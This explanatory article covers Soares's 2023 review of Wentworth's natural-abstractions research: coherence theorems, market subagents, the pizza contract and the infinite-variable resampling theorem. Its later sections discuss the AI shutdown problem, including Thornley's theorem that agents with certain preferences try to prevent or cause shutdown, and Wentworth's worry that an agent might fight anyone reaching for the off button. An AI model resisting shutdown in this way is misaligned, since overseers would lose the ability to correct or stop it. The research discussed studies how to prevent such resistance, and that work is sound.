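# Nate Soares's 2023 review of John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions and agency

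## The review and the research it judged

Natural abstractions are a topic in AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems do what people want. A natural abstraction is a short summary of part of the world that many different minds would come to use because it helps them make predictions. Temperature is a plausible example, since one number covers most of what anyone needs to predict about the air in a room without tracking each molecule. If a human brain and an artificial neural network come to use the same summaries, people have some hope of understanding what the network represents. John Wentworth has worked for years on turning that idea into mathematics. Filan (2022) introduced him as an independent alignment researcher in *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*.

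On 28 March 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, posted *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* on LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth publishes most of his work. Soares had studied the work the year before, and his understanding of it came from conversations and written chats that were by then more than a year old. Some of the conversations took place on a cross-country journey the two men took together, which airline trouble stretched to about 36 hours, and Soares asked questions throughout. He had wanted to write a better review but never managed to summarize what he had learned, so he posted what he had, including part of a chat log.

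Two related pieces came out the same month. On 16 March, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) summarised Wentworth's agenda in *Natural Abstractions*, wrote out formal proofs of several of his results and criticised his progress. Soares thought their post was better than his own review overall, more thorough and more exact about where the mathematics went wrong. He published his review anyway, mainly because he thought he could explain why anyone should want natural abstractions in the first place. On 25 March, Soares (2023) published *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which condenses a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and a conversation between Wentworth and Soares the next morning. Wentworth said he did not feel that the dialogue misrepresented him in any important way.

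### What Wentworth set out to do

Wentworth told Filan that he came to the subject from biology and from financial markets. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions. If someone drops a sugar cube into its water, the cell tracks the sugar concentration over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Yet biologists model the cell with equations for changing chemical quantities, and they have no method for getting from those equations to a goal or a world model. Neural networks pose the same difficulty, because they are enormous arrays of numbers that still give a strong impression of trying to do something.

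Part of his answer is a search for selection theorems, results about what kind of agent a selection process, such as evolution, training or a market, tends to produce. In *Selection Theorems*, published on 28 September 2021, Wentworth asked three things about any agent: which components it has, what passes between those components and the world, and how they relate to the underlying physical system. His standard example is the coherence theorems, according to which a system wastes resources or leaves itself open to exploitation unless it maximises some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. The theorems supply two components, a utility function and a set of probabilities. But they assume that somebody has specified the available bets in advance, and they connect the utility function to the physical system only through behaviour. Wentworth thought them a good example of a selection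 theorem but a poor fit to real agents. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a plain-language summary, points out that selection need not be biological. A researcher selects by scrapping some AI designs and keeping others, and a market selects by bankrupting bad traders.

Soares's review is mostly about natural abstractions. It touches on selection theorems only through a claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents are.

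*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which Wentworth posted on 6 April 2021, gives the fullest early statement of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis consists of three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains the information that matters far away from that system. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

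Wentworth's examples make the first claim easy to believe. A metal gear contains a huge number of rattling atoms, but an engineer needs only the gear's angle of rotation to predict what the gearbox will do. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a hill, from the slope to the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets consistent speeds. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argued that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

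Natural abstractions appeal to alignment researchers because people value things like trees, cars and other people, and care hardly at all about the quantum state of the world. Anyone who wants to specify human values to a machine must therefore first specify trees and cars. Children offer some encouragement that this is feasible. A baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. By the rough count Wentworth gave Filan, a learner that considered every possible way of sorting images into apples and non-apples would need about two to the power of a million. Babies must therefore start with some sense of which groupings are worth a word, and natural abstractions would explain where that sense comes from. This argument shows that human learners have strong preferences among concepts, whether built in or acquired early, but not whether an artificial system would have the same ones.

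*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* treats the hypothesis as an empirical question that researchers did not yet have the tools to answer. Wentworth planned to simulate realistic systems in low-level detail, compute which information remains relevant at a distance, and check whether there is only a small amount of it and whether people recognise it. He would then train various learning systems in simulated worlds with known abstractions and examine the systems' internals. He ultimately wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and writes them in a standard form. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, funded the work, and he planned to spend at least six months on it. He admitted that he did not yet know what the theorems about convergence should be.

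A year later, in May 2022, Wentworth told Filan that he had "some pretty decent theorems" for worlds where, as in ours, things interact directly only with their neighbours. The main one was his Telephone Theorem of 2021, under which only information carried by exact constraints survives in the limit of long distance. When Filan asked how many kinds of agent would share the resulting abstractions, Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not yet address the question. The theorems concerned what information travels through the world, while the claim that different agents converge on the same abstractions still rested on argument and example. The field has stayed small. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of alignment research, puts it at between one and ten full-time workers.

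### A coin, a box of gas and a window

Three terms from probability theory recur in the dispute, and one example illustrates all three. A bag holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it repeatedly. The coin's identity is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model includes to explain the observations.

If the first flip comes up heads, the chance of heads on the second rises from 50% to 82%, because the coin is now probably the one that favours heads. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is expressed in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For the two flips, it is about 0.32 bits. If the person then reveals that the coin favours heads, the second flip has a 90% chance of heads whatever the first one did, and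 the mutual information between them drops to zero. Statisticians call the flips conditionally independent given the coin.

Wentworth's formal notion of abstraction has the same structure, with far-apart pieces of the world in place of the coin flips. One example is a pair of resistors at opposite ends of an electronic circuit. Once an engineer knows how each resistor relates voltage to current, she can learn nothing more about the motion of molecules in one from the motion in the other. The relation between voltage and current is the summary here, as the coin's identity is for the flips.

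Soares began his own case for natural abstractions with a box of gas, asking how well someone could predict the velocity of one numbered particle, particle 57, after a long time. A predictor with precise enough knowledge of the starting state, and enough computing power to follow every collision, could work it out. Anyone with much less can do no better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the formula for how velocities are distributed among gas particles. The formula's only input from the starting state is the average energy per particle. Wentworth had used nearly the same example in 2021, with balls bouncing in a box. Chaos magnifies any uncertainty about their starting positions until the only useful information left is the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box.

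Soares drew a claim about the limits of intelligence from the gas example. A physics student's predictions improve as the student works out what is going on, but they stop improving at the Maxwell–Boltzmann formula. A slightly cleverer mind does not discover some "double-energy" that predicts better. Extra intelligence does not improve the predictions over the long stretch between the formula and a perfect simulation of every particle. Soares concluded that even a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, would have to use the concept of energy or something equivalent. He did not prove this, but he expected that known ideas about chaotic systems would yield a theorem, though he had not seen one written from this point of view.

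The "wild hope", as he called it, is that all human concepts are a little like energy. He knew that the gas is far from ordinary life, since trees and windows are much more complicated than energy, and there is no equally crisp answer to which concepts are best for someone who can't simulate everything. But he was encouraged that formulas from equilibrium physics work well in a universe that has not reached equilibrium, and thought idealised concepts might "degrade cleanly" into everyday ones. One reader found this puzzling, because if limited minds fall back on the idealised concept when reality is too complicated to compute, the human concept of a window should already be the idealised one.

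Soares saw two uses for a theory of this kind. It might help people recognise familiar concepts inside an AI system, which would make the system less alien, and distinguish the concepts they care about from similar ones. It might also help them shape the system's learning so that it forms concepts humans recognise. Soares credited Wentworth with the first idea. The second had been his main hope when he worked on the problem at MIRI some years earlier, independently of Wentworth, but his attempts had not worked out. He read Wentworth's work so closely partly because he hoped Wentworth would get further.

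Energy remains useful for predicting a gas because physics conserves it, while collisions scramble nearly everything else. As Soares reconstructed Wentworth's thinking, this gives a first definition: the abstractions that every mind finds useful are the conserved quantities. That definition is much too strict, since the laws of physics don't conserve windows or their width and tint. The theory has to loosen its idea of what makes energy special in order to cover windows too.

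The looser version comes from the Boltzmann distribution, the general rule behind the gas formula. Under this rule, the probability of finding a small part of a system in some state falls exponentially as the energy of that state rises. Soares used dice to explain why the part must be small enough that its own state hardly affects the rest. If two dice add up to 5, the first cannot be a six, which is more than we could infer from the average of 2.5 alone. If two thousand dice add up to 5,000, the total adds almost no information beyond the average. On this account, the rule requires that an observer can reliably infer the average energy from the surroundings. Conservation in a system at equilibrium guarantees that, and other arrangements might too. Physicists already rely on this inference when they let a few particles strike a thermometer and then treat the energy of the whole gas as known.

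Windows pass the looser test, because if you forgot everything about one window, you could still make a good guess at its width, height, tint and texture by looking at all the others. The biased coin passes too. If you erase one flip out of a hundred, the other 99 leave practically no doubt about which coin it was, although you can only guess the erased result with 90% confidence. The abstraction is whatever an observer can recover in this way, and the rest is local detail.

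Soares found the idea interesting but was not sure that it made sense. Learning about one window from others requires someone to have already sorted the windows from the doors and the paintings, so the definition of "window" seems to depend on itself. He could not tell whether this circularity ruined the idea. The coin example does not resolve the problem, because its flips are already labelled as flips of one coin, and objects in the world have no such labels. A reader of Wentworth's 2021 proposal raised a related problem. Short summaries can predict only other summaries, not every low-level detail, so nobody can judge whether a summary is good without first knowing which others matter.

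When Soares pressed him, Wentworth offered theorems. Soares could make sense of the resampling theorem only for an infinite collection of variables. He thought the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem assumed the existence of the short summaries it was supposed to explain.

### The verdict and the charge of overselling

Soares described his overall reaction as a mix of hope, disappointment and exasperation. He was hopeful about the questions, which he thought could teach the field a great deal, and about Wentworth's intuitions about them. He was disappointed that Wentworth repeatedly presented a technical result that did not seem very insightful, drew conclusions that did not seem to follow from it, and then enthusiastically moved in a direction that did not look promising. He was still "on net" enthusiastic about the research directions, because he thought learning not to read too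 much into one's own theorems is easier than acquiring good research intuitions. He was less enthusiastic than Wentworth, partly because he doubted that natural abstractions would lead to a workable account of human values.

Soares was exasperated by how Wentworth presented his results, which he called "oversold and underwhelming". His example was the post that introduced the Telephone Theorem, where Wentworth wrote that his theorems show that the summaries people use are estimates of exact constraints "in the systems around us". Soares took this to mean that Wentworth could trace the English sentence back to the mathematics step by step, but Soares could not find the steps. He considered a kinder reading, in which Wentworth held some beliefs, had some suggestive mathematics, and did not expect the mathematics to persuade anyone of the beliefs. Wentworth saw a draft and rejected that reading.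 Soares thought the problem mattered beyond this one post because researchers in a small field have to trust each other's descriptions of what they have shown. He asked Wentworth to take more care, but acknowledged that he might have misunderstood.

This picture did not match one reader's experience. He wrote in the comments that he asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two. In the reader's paraphrase, Wentworth usually answered that he thought he was making progress but had nothing that would definitely convince an outsider, and no very robust mathematics so far. So the reader had assumed that Wentworth was still looking for reasonable definitions, and felt "very non-mislead". But he added that much of this impression came from short conversations, and that someone who knew only the posts might have formed a different one.

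That qualification weakens the defence considerably, since Soares's example of overselling was a sentence in a post. Soares replied that Wentworth had given him the same spoken warnings but had still oversold the results, partly, he thought, because Wentworth had not understood the limits of his own theorems. He conceded that it is hard to distinguish a researcher who has learned something from mathematics but cannot say exactly what from one who does not understand it and is overselling. He would have leaned towards the first description if Wentworth had been able to show more convincingly how trees and windows relate to his conserved quantities in messy, finite cases. He also noted that the conversations were old and that Wentworth might have changed since.

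Wentworth replied that his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied had been at a high point during their discussions. He had still been digesting the results and working out the next obstacles, partly with Soares's help, and he had "definitely underestimated" how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations. He doubted that this fully explained why Soares and the reader had formed such different impressions.

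Replying to Chan, Lang and Jenner, Wentworth admitted more specifically that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much in one passage they had picked out. His intuitions about physics had led him to assume for a while that information carried by exact constraints would also be small in quantity. He said that he had not shown this, and that it was arguably not true in general.

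## Does a market of rational traders act as one agent?

The first technical claim Soares criticized in his review was about markets. Wentworth preferred markets to single agents as a model of intelligence because a group of traders can be impossible to cheat and still turn down free money. Soares thought this argument was "straightforwardly wrong", and this is the only dispute in the review where he changed Wentworth's mind immediately.

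### What a coherence theorem leaves out

Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. A trader who charges a penny per swap can sell her three swaps that leave her with the fruit she started with and three pennies less. Philosophers call this a money pump, and much of what people call coherence theorems rests on arguments of this kind. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. One axiom is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them.

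Incomplete preferences violate that axiom. An agent with a preferential gap between A and B won't trade either for the other, even when offered a small bonus, whereas an indifferent agent would make the trade for an extra penny.

Wentworth became interested in such gaps when he asked what utility function the world's financial markets maximise. In his 2019 post *Why Subagents?* he concluded that they don't maximise one, because a market's choices depend on how wealth is divided among its traders, which can't be worked out from the market's total holdings. This conflicts with a loose reading of the coherence theorems, which suggests that markets must maximise something because they are hard to exploit.

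The traders in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* make this easy to check. Alice cares twice as much about peppers as about mushrooms, Bob cares twice as much about mushrooms, and both value each extra unit less than the last. Suppose the whole market holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and an outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom. If Alice owns nearly everything, the trade goes through, since she would part with a mushroom for anything over about half a pepper. If Bob owns nearly everything, it fails, since he wants about two. (Soares's own figures are larger and contain a slip in a derivative, which swaps the two traders' equilibrium holdings, but the point survives it.)

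Wentworth then argued more generally that any system with incomplete but not circular preferences behaves like a committee of utility maximisers, or subagents, in which every member has a veto. He suspected that people are better described this way too. He also believed that economists already knew the result about markets, under the name "nonexistence of a representative agent". Two readers who later searched the economics literature found no result general enough to support him, and one was 90% sure that economists instead use the term when discussing whether a market's preferences resemble those of a typical individual.

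A market of this kind is safe from money pumps, since no sequence of trades leaves it with a sure loss. But a system that is safe in this way can still pass up guaranteed gains. Imagine a shopper who won't trade a mushroom for a pepper, or a pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can take anything from her, but she would gain a mushroom if she accepted both trades. Soares conceded that he had sometimes blurred this distinction by using "you can't pump money out of it" as shorthand for a larger set of conditions. But he disputed that competent traders would pass up the gain.

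### Alice, Bob and the missing four dollars

The review illustrates the dispute with a market of two people, Alice and Bob. An alien offers the market a deal under which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The alien then offers a deal under which Bob loses $1 and Alice gains $3, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both deals, each would have gained $2.

Soares's simplest answer was that Alice and Bob take both deals and even out the gains with side payments. This works even if only one deal ever arrives, because Bob can pay Alice $2 out of his $3 and leave each of them a dollar ahead. If they can't make payments when the deal comes, they can sign a contract in advance, before they know whom the deals will favour. His third answer needs no side payments or enforceable contracts, but unlike the others it relies on an unusual decision theory. Agents that follow logical decision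 theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses the policy that does best overall rather than the act that looks best at the moment, will accept whichever deal comes. In the dialogue's example, a single deal will give one of them $1,000,000 and cost the other $1, with equal odds of each being the winner. Both keep to a joint policy of accepting because it is worth about $500,000 to each in expectation.

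Wentworth reasonably objected that the two agents' utility functions have no common scale, so they don't determine which split of the gains maximises the total. Soares agreed, and said that the agents need further information, such as what each considers fair. He thought this was a small requirement, since the agents would otherwise forgo the money.

By Soares's account, Wentworth did not follow the argument when Soares put it abstractly, and accepted it only after Soares reduced it to an example. Wentworth later commented that the argument was correct, at least for markets of fairly intelligent agents, and that it had changed his thinking a lot. He also pointed out, as Soares had not, that if real traders are passing up certain gains, somebody could earn a lot of money by selling them insurance-like contracts that capture those gains.

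Wentworth still defended a claim about the systems that exist now. The pancreas and the thalamus won't negotiate side deals over the body's energy supply, nor will the parts of a bacterium, and traders on real markets coordinate badly. He argued that anyone who wants to learn what humans value needs a theory of humans as they are, and that "can't be money-pumped" may describe most of them better than "maximises a utility function". Soares readily accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he didn't see why alignment researchers should care.

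Wentworth's remaining disagreement is that a mind that starts out as a market of weak subagents might not choose, as it gets smarter, to become the sort of market Soares described. If his own values are a market of subagents, he wrote, he isn't sure he would want to improve himself by making each subagent better at bargaining. He had started with the broader position that markets are a better model of intelligence in general, and had narrowed it to the claim that they better describe some minds that haven't yet learned to bargain.

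### A contract over pizza

For more than a year neither man developed the argument. Then the philosopher Elliott Thornley entered a contest, the AI Alignment Awards, with a proposal that gave it some urgency. Thornley was working on the shutdown problem of how to design an AI that pursues goals competently but lets people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out one of Thornley's theorems. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the off button will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Thornley proposed giving the agent a gap in its preferences, so that it prefers neither being on nor being off and won't give up anything to get either.

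That would be a fragile fix if agents tend to close their own gaps. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that they do. The post opens by quoting *Why Subagents?* and saying that Soares had convinced Wentworth it was wrong. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell then imagine that they have to share a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
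| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Someone occasionally offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, and either of them can veto the swap. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So if they have mushroom, they never reach pepperoni by way of anchovy, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

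No utility function fits the pair's choices. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom would have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, but the pair prefers pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when they contain a trio like this, in which the system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them.

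John and David can fix this with a contract, signed before any offers arrive, in which each gives up a veto. The terms depend on how many offers of each kind they expect. Suppose they expect 10 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 20 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes entirely, John gains 30 units of utility and David gains nothing, because the extra pepperoni only makes up for the anchovy he loses. Instead, John always allows mushroom-to-anchovy swaps, and a coin toss at signing decides whether David allows anchovy-to-pepperoni swaps. On average, 10 pizzas then go from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. The net effect is 10 fewer mushroom pizzas and 10 more pepperoni, so each man expects to gain 10 units.

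Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a balance always exists. Removing both vetoes may make anchovy more or less common than before. One veto can then be restored with gradually rising probability until anchovy is as common as it was. Strongly incomplete preferences are therefore unstable, because the system can do better by its own standards if it commits to completing them. They also show that preferences without such a trio fit a utility function. On this argument, systems that can make commitments end up as utility maximisers unless the bargaining fails.

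The post is candid about its gaps:

- The traders never accept a worse pizza in the hope of swapping it for a better one. If vegetarians keep offering sausage for mushroom, mushroom is worth more than the table says.
- They ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this fits cases where a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand.
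- What a pizza is worth as a bargaining chip changes as time runs out or news arrives, so the contract would have to fix a policy rather than a list of preferences.
- John and David share the same beliefs about which offers will come. If they disagree, there may be no coin that both find attractive, though they could then bet with each other.

One commenter added a case that a coin toss can't easily resolve. Two people are slowly dying on an island, and a boat may come that can save only one. Neither would agree to the other's rescue, and no later trade could compensate the one left to die, so they would probably fight rather than make a contract.

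### Whether the gaps have to close

Thornley replied that the argument covers only agents that choose by short-sighted veto, rejecting any swap that some part of them dislikes. In February, *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) had already made the general point that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, since they rest on substantive assumptions. It added that the argument for completeness needs an assumption that is probably false.

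He proposed another rule, under which the agent looks ahead and may choose freely between options it can't compare, but never takes something worse than an option it has already turned down. If the agent holds mushroom and can see that swapping to anchovy will lead to pepperoni, it swaps. It gets the benefit of the contract without signing one, and it still has no preference between anchovy and mushroom when anchovy won't lead to anything better.

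Wentworth and Lorell could answer that real agents don't always see ahead. Thornley replied that an agent that can't foresee the pepperoni doesn't know it missed anything, so it has no reason to change. A far-sighted designer might still complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepted that and called it "a cool result in its own right", but it is a claim about designers, whereas the coherence arguments were supposed to show that advanced agents would make themselves into utility maximisers.

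He also found that the designer's advantage depends on how likely each choice is to be a mistake. Suppose a short-sighted agent can't compare A and B. Half the time, a better version of A had been available, so taking A is a mistake, and the other half, the same is true of B. The agent then errs half the time, whichever option the designer makes it prefer.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, published in August 2023, gave the objection a formal basis. Under his rule, an agent compares whole plans, discards any that is strictly worse than another it could have followed, and picks arbitrarily among the rest. He proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, with or without uncertainty about what will happen. In the dialogue, Soares and Wentworth had both assumed that an agent that resists money pumps and also takes every certain gain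 must have a utility function. On Petersen's definitions this doesn't follow, because an agent can take every such gain and still have gaps in its preferences.

The harder question is whether the gaps in the agent's preferences last. One commenter suspected that Thornley's rule merely fills them in a little with each decision. Petersen calls this worry trammelling. For agents that know what choices lie ahead, he answers with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean the mule preferred water. For agents that meet choices they had never considered, he proves limits on how far the gaps can be filled in. If no new options appear, the choice stays arbitrary. If new options appear, and the agent can rank options within groups but not between them, the best option in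 each group remains open to it however many choices it faces. He acknowledges that the mule argument is conceptual rather than a proof, and he leaves out cases that combine unforeseen choices with chance events.

Wentworth worked through the post a couple of months later and thought that Petersen had defined the problem away. He argued that an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it has done all its trammelling at time zero. It might pick a plan in which the off button stays unpressed and then fight anyone who reaches for it, "which sounds like not-at-all what I wanted for the shutdown problem!" Petersen answered that the arbitrary choice at the start matters because it shows that the agent has no wish to shift probability from one outcome to the other, and that Thornley's further conditions are what stop it from touching the button. After several rounds they agreed that the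 question was whether a capable agent's behaviour, as opposed to the preferences somebody wrote into it, would still show a gap. Petersen thought his results gave grounds for optimism, but he had not yet worked out how an agent following both his rule and Thornley's conditions would behave. His theorem is a good answer to the claim that incomplete preferences must waste resources, but it doesn't by itself produce an AI that allows shutdown.

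Thornley's 2025 work addresses that problem by proposing to train agents that have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length, where a life ends at shutdown. For a given shutdown time, an agent might prefer more money in its user's account to less, but have no preference about when the shutdown comes. He defines a lack of preference as choosing at random, so trainers can aim for it directly by giving lower reward to agents that keep choosing the same length. He and his co-authors found that the method worked on some simple learning agents. Thornley argues that such agents would not have to complete their preferences to escape money pumps, because they can make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson considers that irrational because it lets past events decide what an agent prefers now. Thornley replies that an engineer only needs this behaviour to be possible.

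Others have since tried different approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority, as if obeying it were worth infinitely more than any other task. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026), a forum post from May, draws on Petersen to reject the familiar inference that a useful AI can't be exploitable and must therefore be a dangerous utility maximiser. It proposes debating instead which agents are easier to train and which ones companies will want to deploy. Thorstad contends that the technical fixes proposed for the shutdown problem reduce performance considerably, and that researchers need better evidence of how strongly AI systems would resist shutdown before they can tell whether the fixes are worth that loss.

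## A theorem that needs infinitely many variables

Wentworth gave up his claim about markets after Soares reduced it to an example with Alice, Bob and an alien. Soares never found such a small test case for the mathematics of natural abstractions. He spent most of his effort on one theorem about information that survives at a distance, and concluded that it did not apply to a world with finitely many variables.

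### The game of telephone

The theorem grew out of Wentworth's 2021 Telephone Theorem, which he named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. M₀ is the original message, and M₁, M₂ and so on are the later whispers. Each player hears only the previous whisper, so the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can't increase as n grows. It also can't go below zero, so it must level off.

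Once it has levelled off, each whisper contains practically the same information about M₀ as the next. Let fₙ(Mₙ) stand for the probabilities that a listener who hears whisper n assigns to each possible original message. Someone who hears two successive whispers knows no more about M₀ than someone who hears only the earlier one. If no information disappears between them, that person also knows no more than someone who hears only the later one. Both listeners must then assign the same probabilities:

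fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

Wentworth calls an equation of this kind a deterministic constraint. In the game, the length of the message might satisfy one even if the players scramble the words. His physical example is a toaster surrounded by layers of air, each affecting the next as one whisper affects the next. Someone measures the toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. He concluded that in the long run information either survives perfectly or disappears.

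The constraint only has to become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and carries on like this. Every cut adds a random error with standard deviation σ. No generation matches the one before, but the average length changes less and less, because each generation has twice as many errors to cancel out. After infinitely many generations, the average still gives the original length to within about σ. In their appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner warn that readers often miss this. Information can travel an infinite distance even if the constraint has zero probability of holding exactly at every step. They also wrote a full proof of the theorem in *Natural Abstractions*, so its truth is not in dispute.

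### Redrawing one variable at a time

The Telephone Theorem is awkward because the surviving information depends on which layers someone chooses. Wentworth (2022) tried to remove that dependence in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. He started from the idea behind the window example, that people can recover a good abstraction from many different places. For example, an engineer can estimate a gear's speed of rotation from any small patch of its metal.

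Wentworth imagined a procedure for isolating information of this kind. It starts with a value for every variable, discards one variable's value, and draws a new one from the probabilities that the other variables imply. It then does the same with another variable, and so on. Any information that survives must have been available from the other variables at every step.

His smallest example is a coin flip and a slip of paper that records the result. If someone discards the flip and redraws it from the paper, the same result comes back. The paper can be redrawn from the coin in the same way, so the result survives forever. If the record has a 10% chance of being wrong, each round of redrawing has roughly a 20% chance of losing the original result, and after 100 rounds almost no trace of it remains.

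This connects the procedure to the game of telephone. If each layer alone determines some quantity, redrawing a variable in one layer can't change that quantity, because the other layers still fix its value. So redrawing conserves everything that survives at a distance, for any choice of layers.

Soares's review quotes a version that does without layers. Take infinitely many variables and call the whole collection X. Let F(X) be the most general function whose value stays the same when someone redraws any one variable given the rest. Choose any endless sequence of distinct variables Y₁, Y₂, … from the collection, and any function f(X) with finite entropy, which means that its value takes a finite number of bits to specify on average. Then, with MI for mutual information and the bar for "given":

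MI( f(X) ; Yₖ, Yₖ₊₁, … | F(X) ) → 0 as k → ∞

Once an observer knows whatever redrawing conserves, variables far along the sequence give vanishingly little information about f(X).

Wentworth only sketched a proof. The argument in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* also relies on the intermediate result that variables still interact directly only with their neighbours after one accounts for the conserved information. He later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof of that result was incorrect. The version in the review does not mention neighbours, and Soares did not particularly doubt that it was true.

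### Finitely many windows

Soares first tried a sequence that repeats one variable forever. However far along an observer looks, that variable is still there and gives full information about itself. Wentworth replied that variables can't repeat. Soares asked whether the theorem worked only with literally infinitely many variables, and Wentworth said yes. A finite collection runs out of distinct variables, so there is nothing arbitrarily far along the sequence for the theorem to describe.

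Soares then constructed an infinite example in which the mutual information was not the limit of its values in the finite approximations. Wentworth told him he had a sign wrong but the point was correct. This mismatch is a serious problem because treating a very large number as infinite is safe only if the large cases approach the infinite one. Soares pointed out that "There are only finitely many windows!" and asked how he could then learn anything about them from the theorem.

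He left both examples in his chat logs and invited readers to reconstruct them. A coin, which is not his example, can illustrate how such a jump arises. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and someone flips it n times and then redraws the flips one by one. If k of the other n − 1 flips are heads, the redrawn flip comes up heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 1). This probability is never 0 or 1, so enough redrawing can turn any sequence of flips into any other, and nothing about the original sequence is preserved forever. Yet the flips share information, since each one is evidence about the coin's bias.

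| Number of flips | What redrawing conserves | Information the first flip shares with the rest, given what redrawing conserves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | Nothing | 0.22 bits |
| 100 | Nothing | 0.27 bits |
| Infinitely many | The long-run frequency of heads | 0 bits |

The finite values rise towards 0.28 bits. With infinitely many flips, redrawing a single flip conserves the long-run frequency of heads. An observer who knows that frequency learns nothing about one flip from the others, so the shared information drops to zero.

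Wentworth had already acknowledged in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* that redrawing eventually erases everything in a finite model, as long as no combination of values is impossible, but he answered that the erasure is very slow in practice. Statisticians use the same procedure, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, to sample from complicated distributions, and in large models the samples often depend on the starting values for an impractically long time. The coin example supports him, since with 1,000 flips the proportion of heads takes roughly half a million redraws to lose most of its connection to its starting value.

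But the answer then depends on how long someone keeps redrawing. In another of Wentworth's examples, a person measures a stick n times, each time with an error of about σ. After t rounds of redrawing, the average measurement has drifted by about σ√(t/n). Information about the stick's length remains if n is much larger than t and is lost if t is much larger than n. Wentworth, who was aiming for a physicist's level of rigour, said he would deal with such subtleties "mainly by ignoring them and hoping a mathematician comes along".

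Physicists use equations that work well in finite approximations and ignore mathematicians who complain that the infinite series diverges. Soares thought Wentworth's theorem did the reverse, because it worked at infinity but gave no interesting result for any finite case. He called this "fatal" because he wanted a theory that covers windows as well as energy. He also found the theorem hard to understand when he couldn't build finite examples of it.

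Slow forgetting is a good reason to expect that some finite version of the theorem is true, but it doesn't give us one. Soares thought the theorem could quite plausibly be repaired. He tried briefly, disagreed with Wentworth about which methods would work, and gave up. The problem was still on his list eleven months later.

### Wentworth's reply

Chan, Lang and Jenner had made the same criticism twelve days before Soares posted his review. They added that a gear's speed, one of Wentworth's favourite examples of an abstraction, matters to someone a few feet away but is a low-level detail, washed out by noise, to someone in another galaxy. A theory that considers only infinite distance would therefore discard it. A theory of everyday concepts has to describe what information survives over moderate distances, and whether abstractions fall into distinct levels or shade into one another.

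Wentworth wrote that he "totally" agreed and had been working on the problem for a couple of months. He also used the problem to defend his informal proofs. He said finite approximations were clearly the right approach, but he hadn't yet known the best way to handle them. He preferred to sketch a proof at the level of detail he expected to survive, and to add rigour only once he had the right definitions.

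One of the three critics sympathised with this, but expected most of the work to be in turning the ideas into substantial results about finite systems. Wentworth's posts had given him the impression that much of the theory was finished. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* does give that impression, since it lists numerical approximation among the "legwork" still to do.

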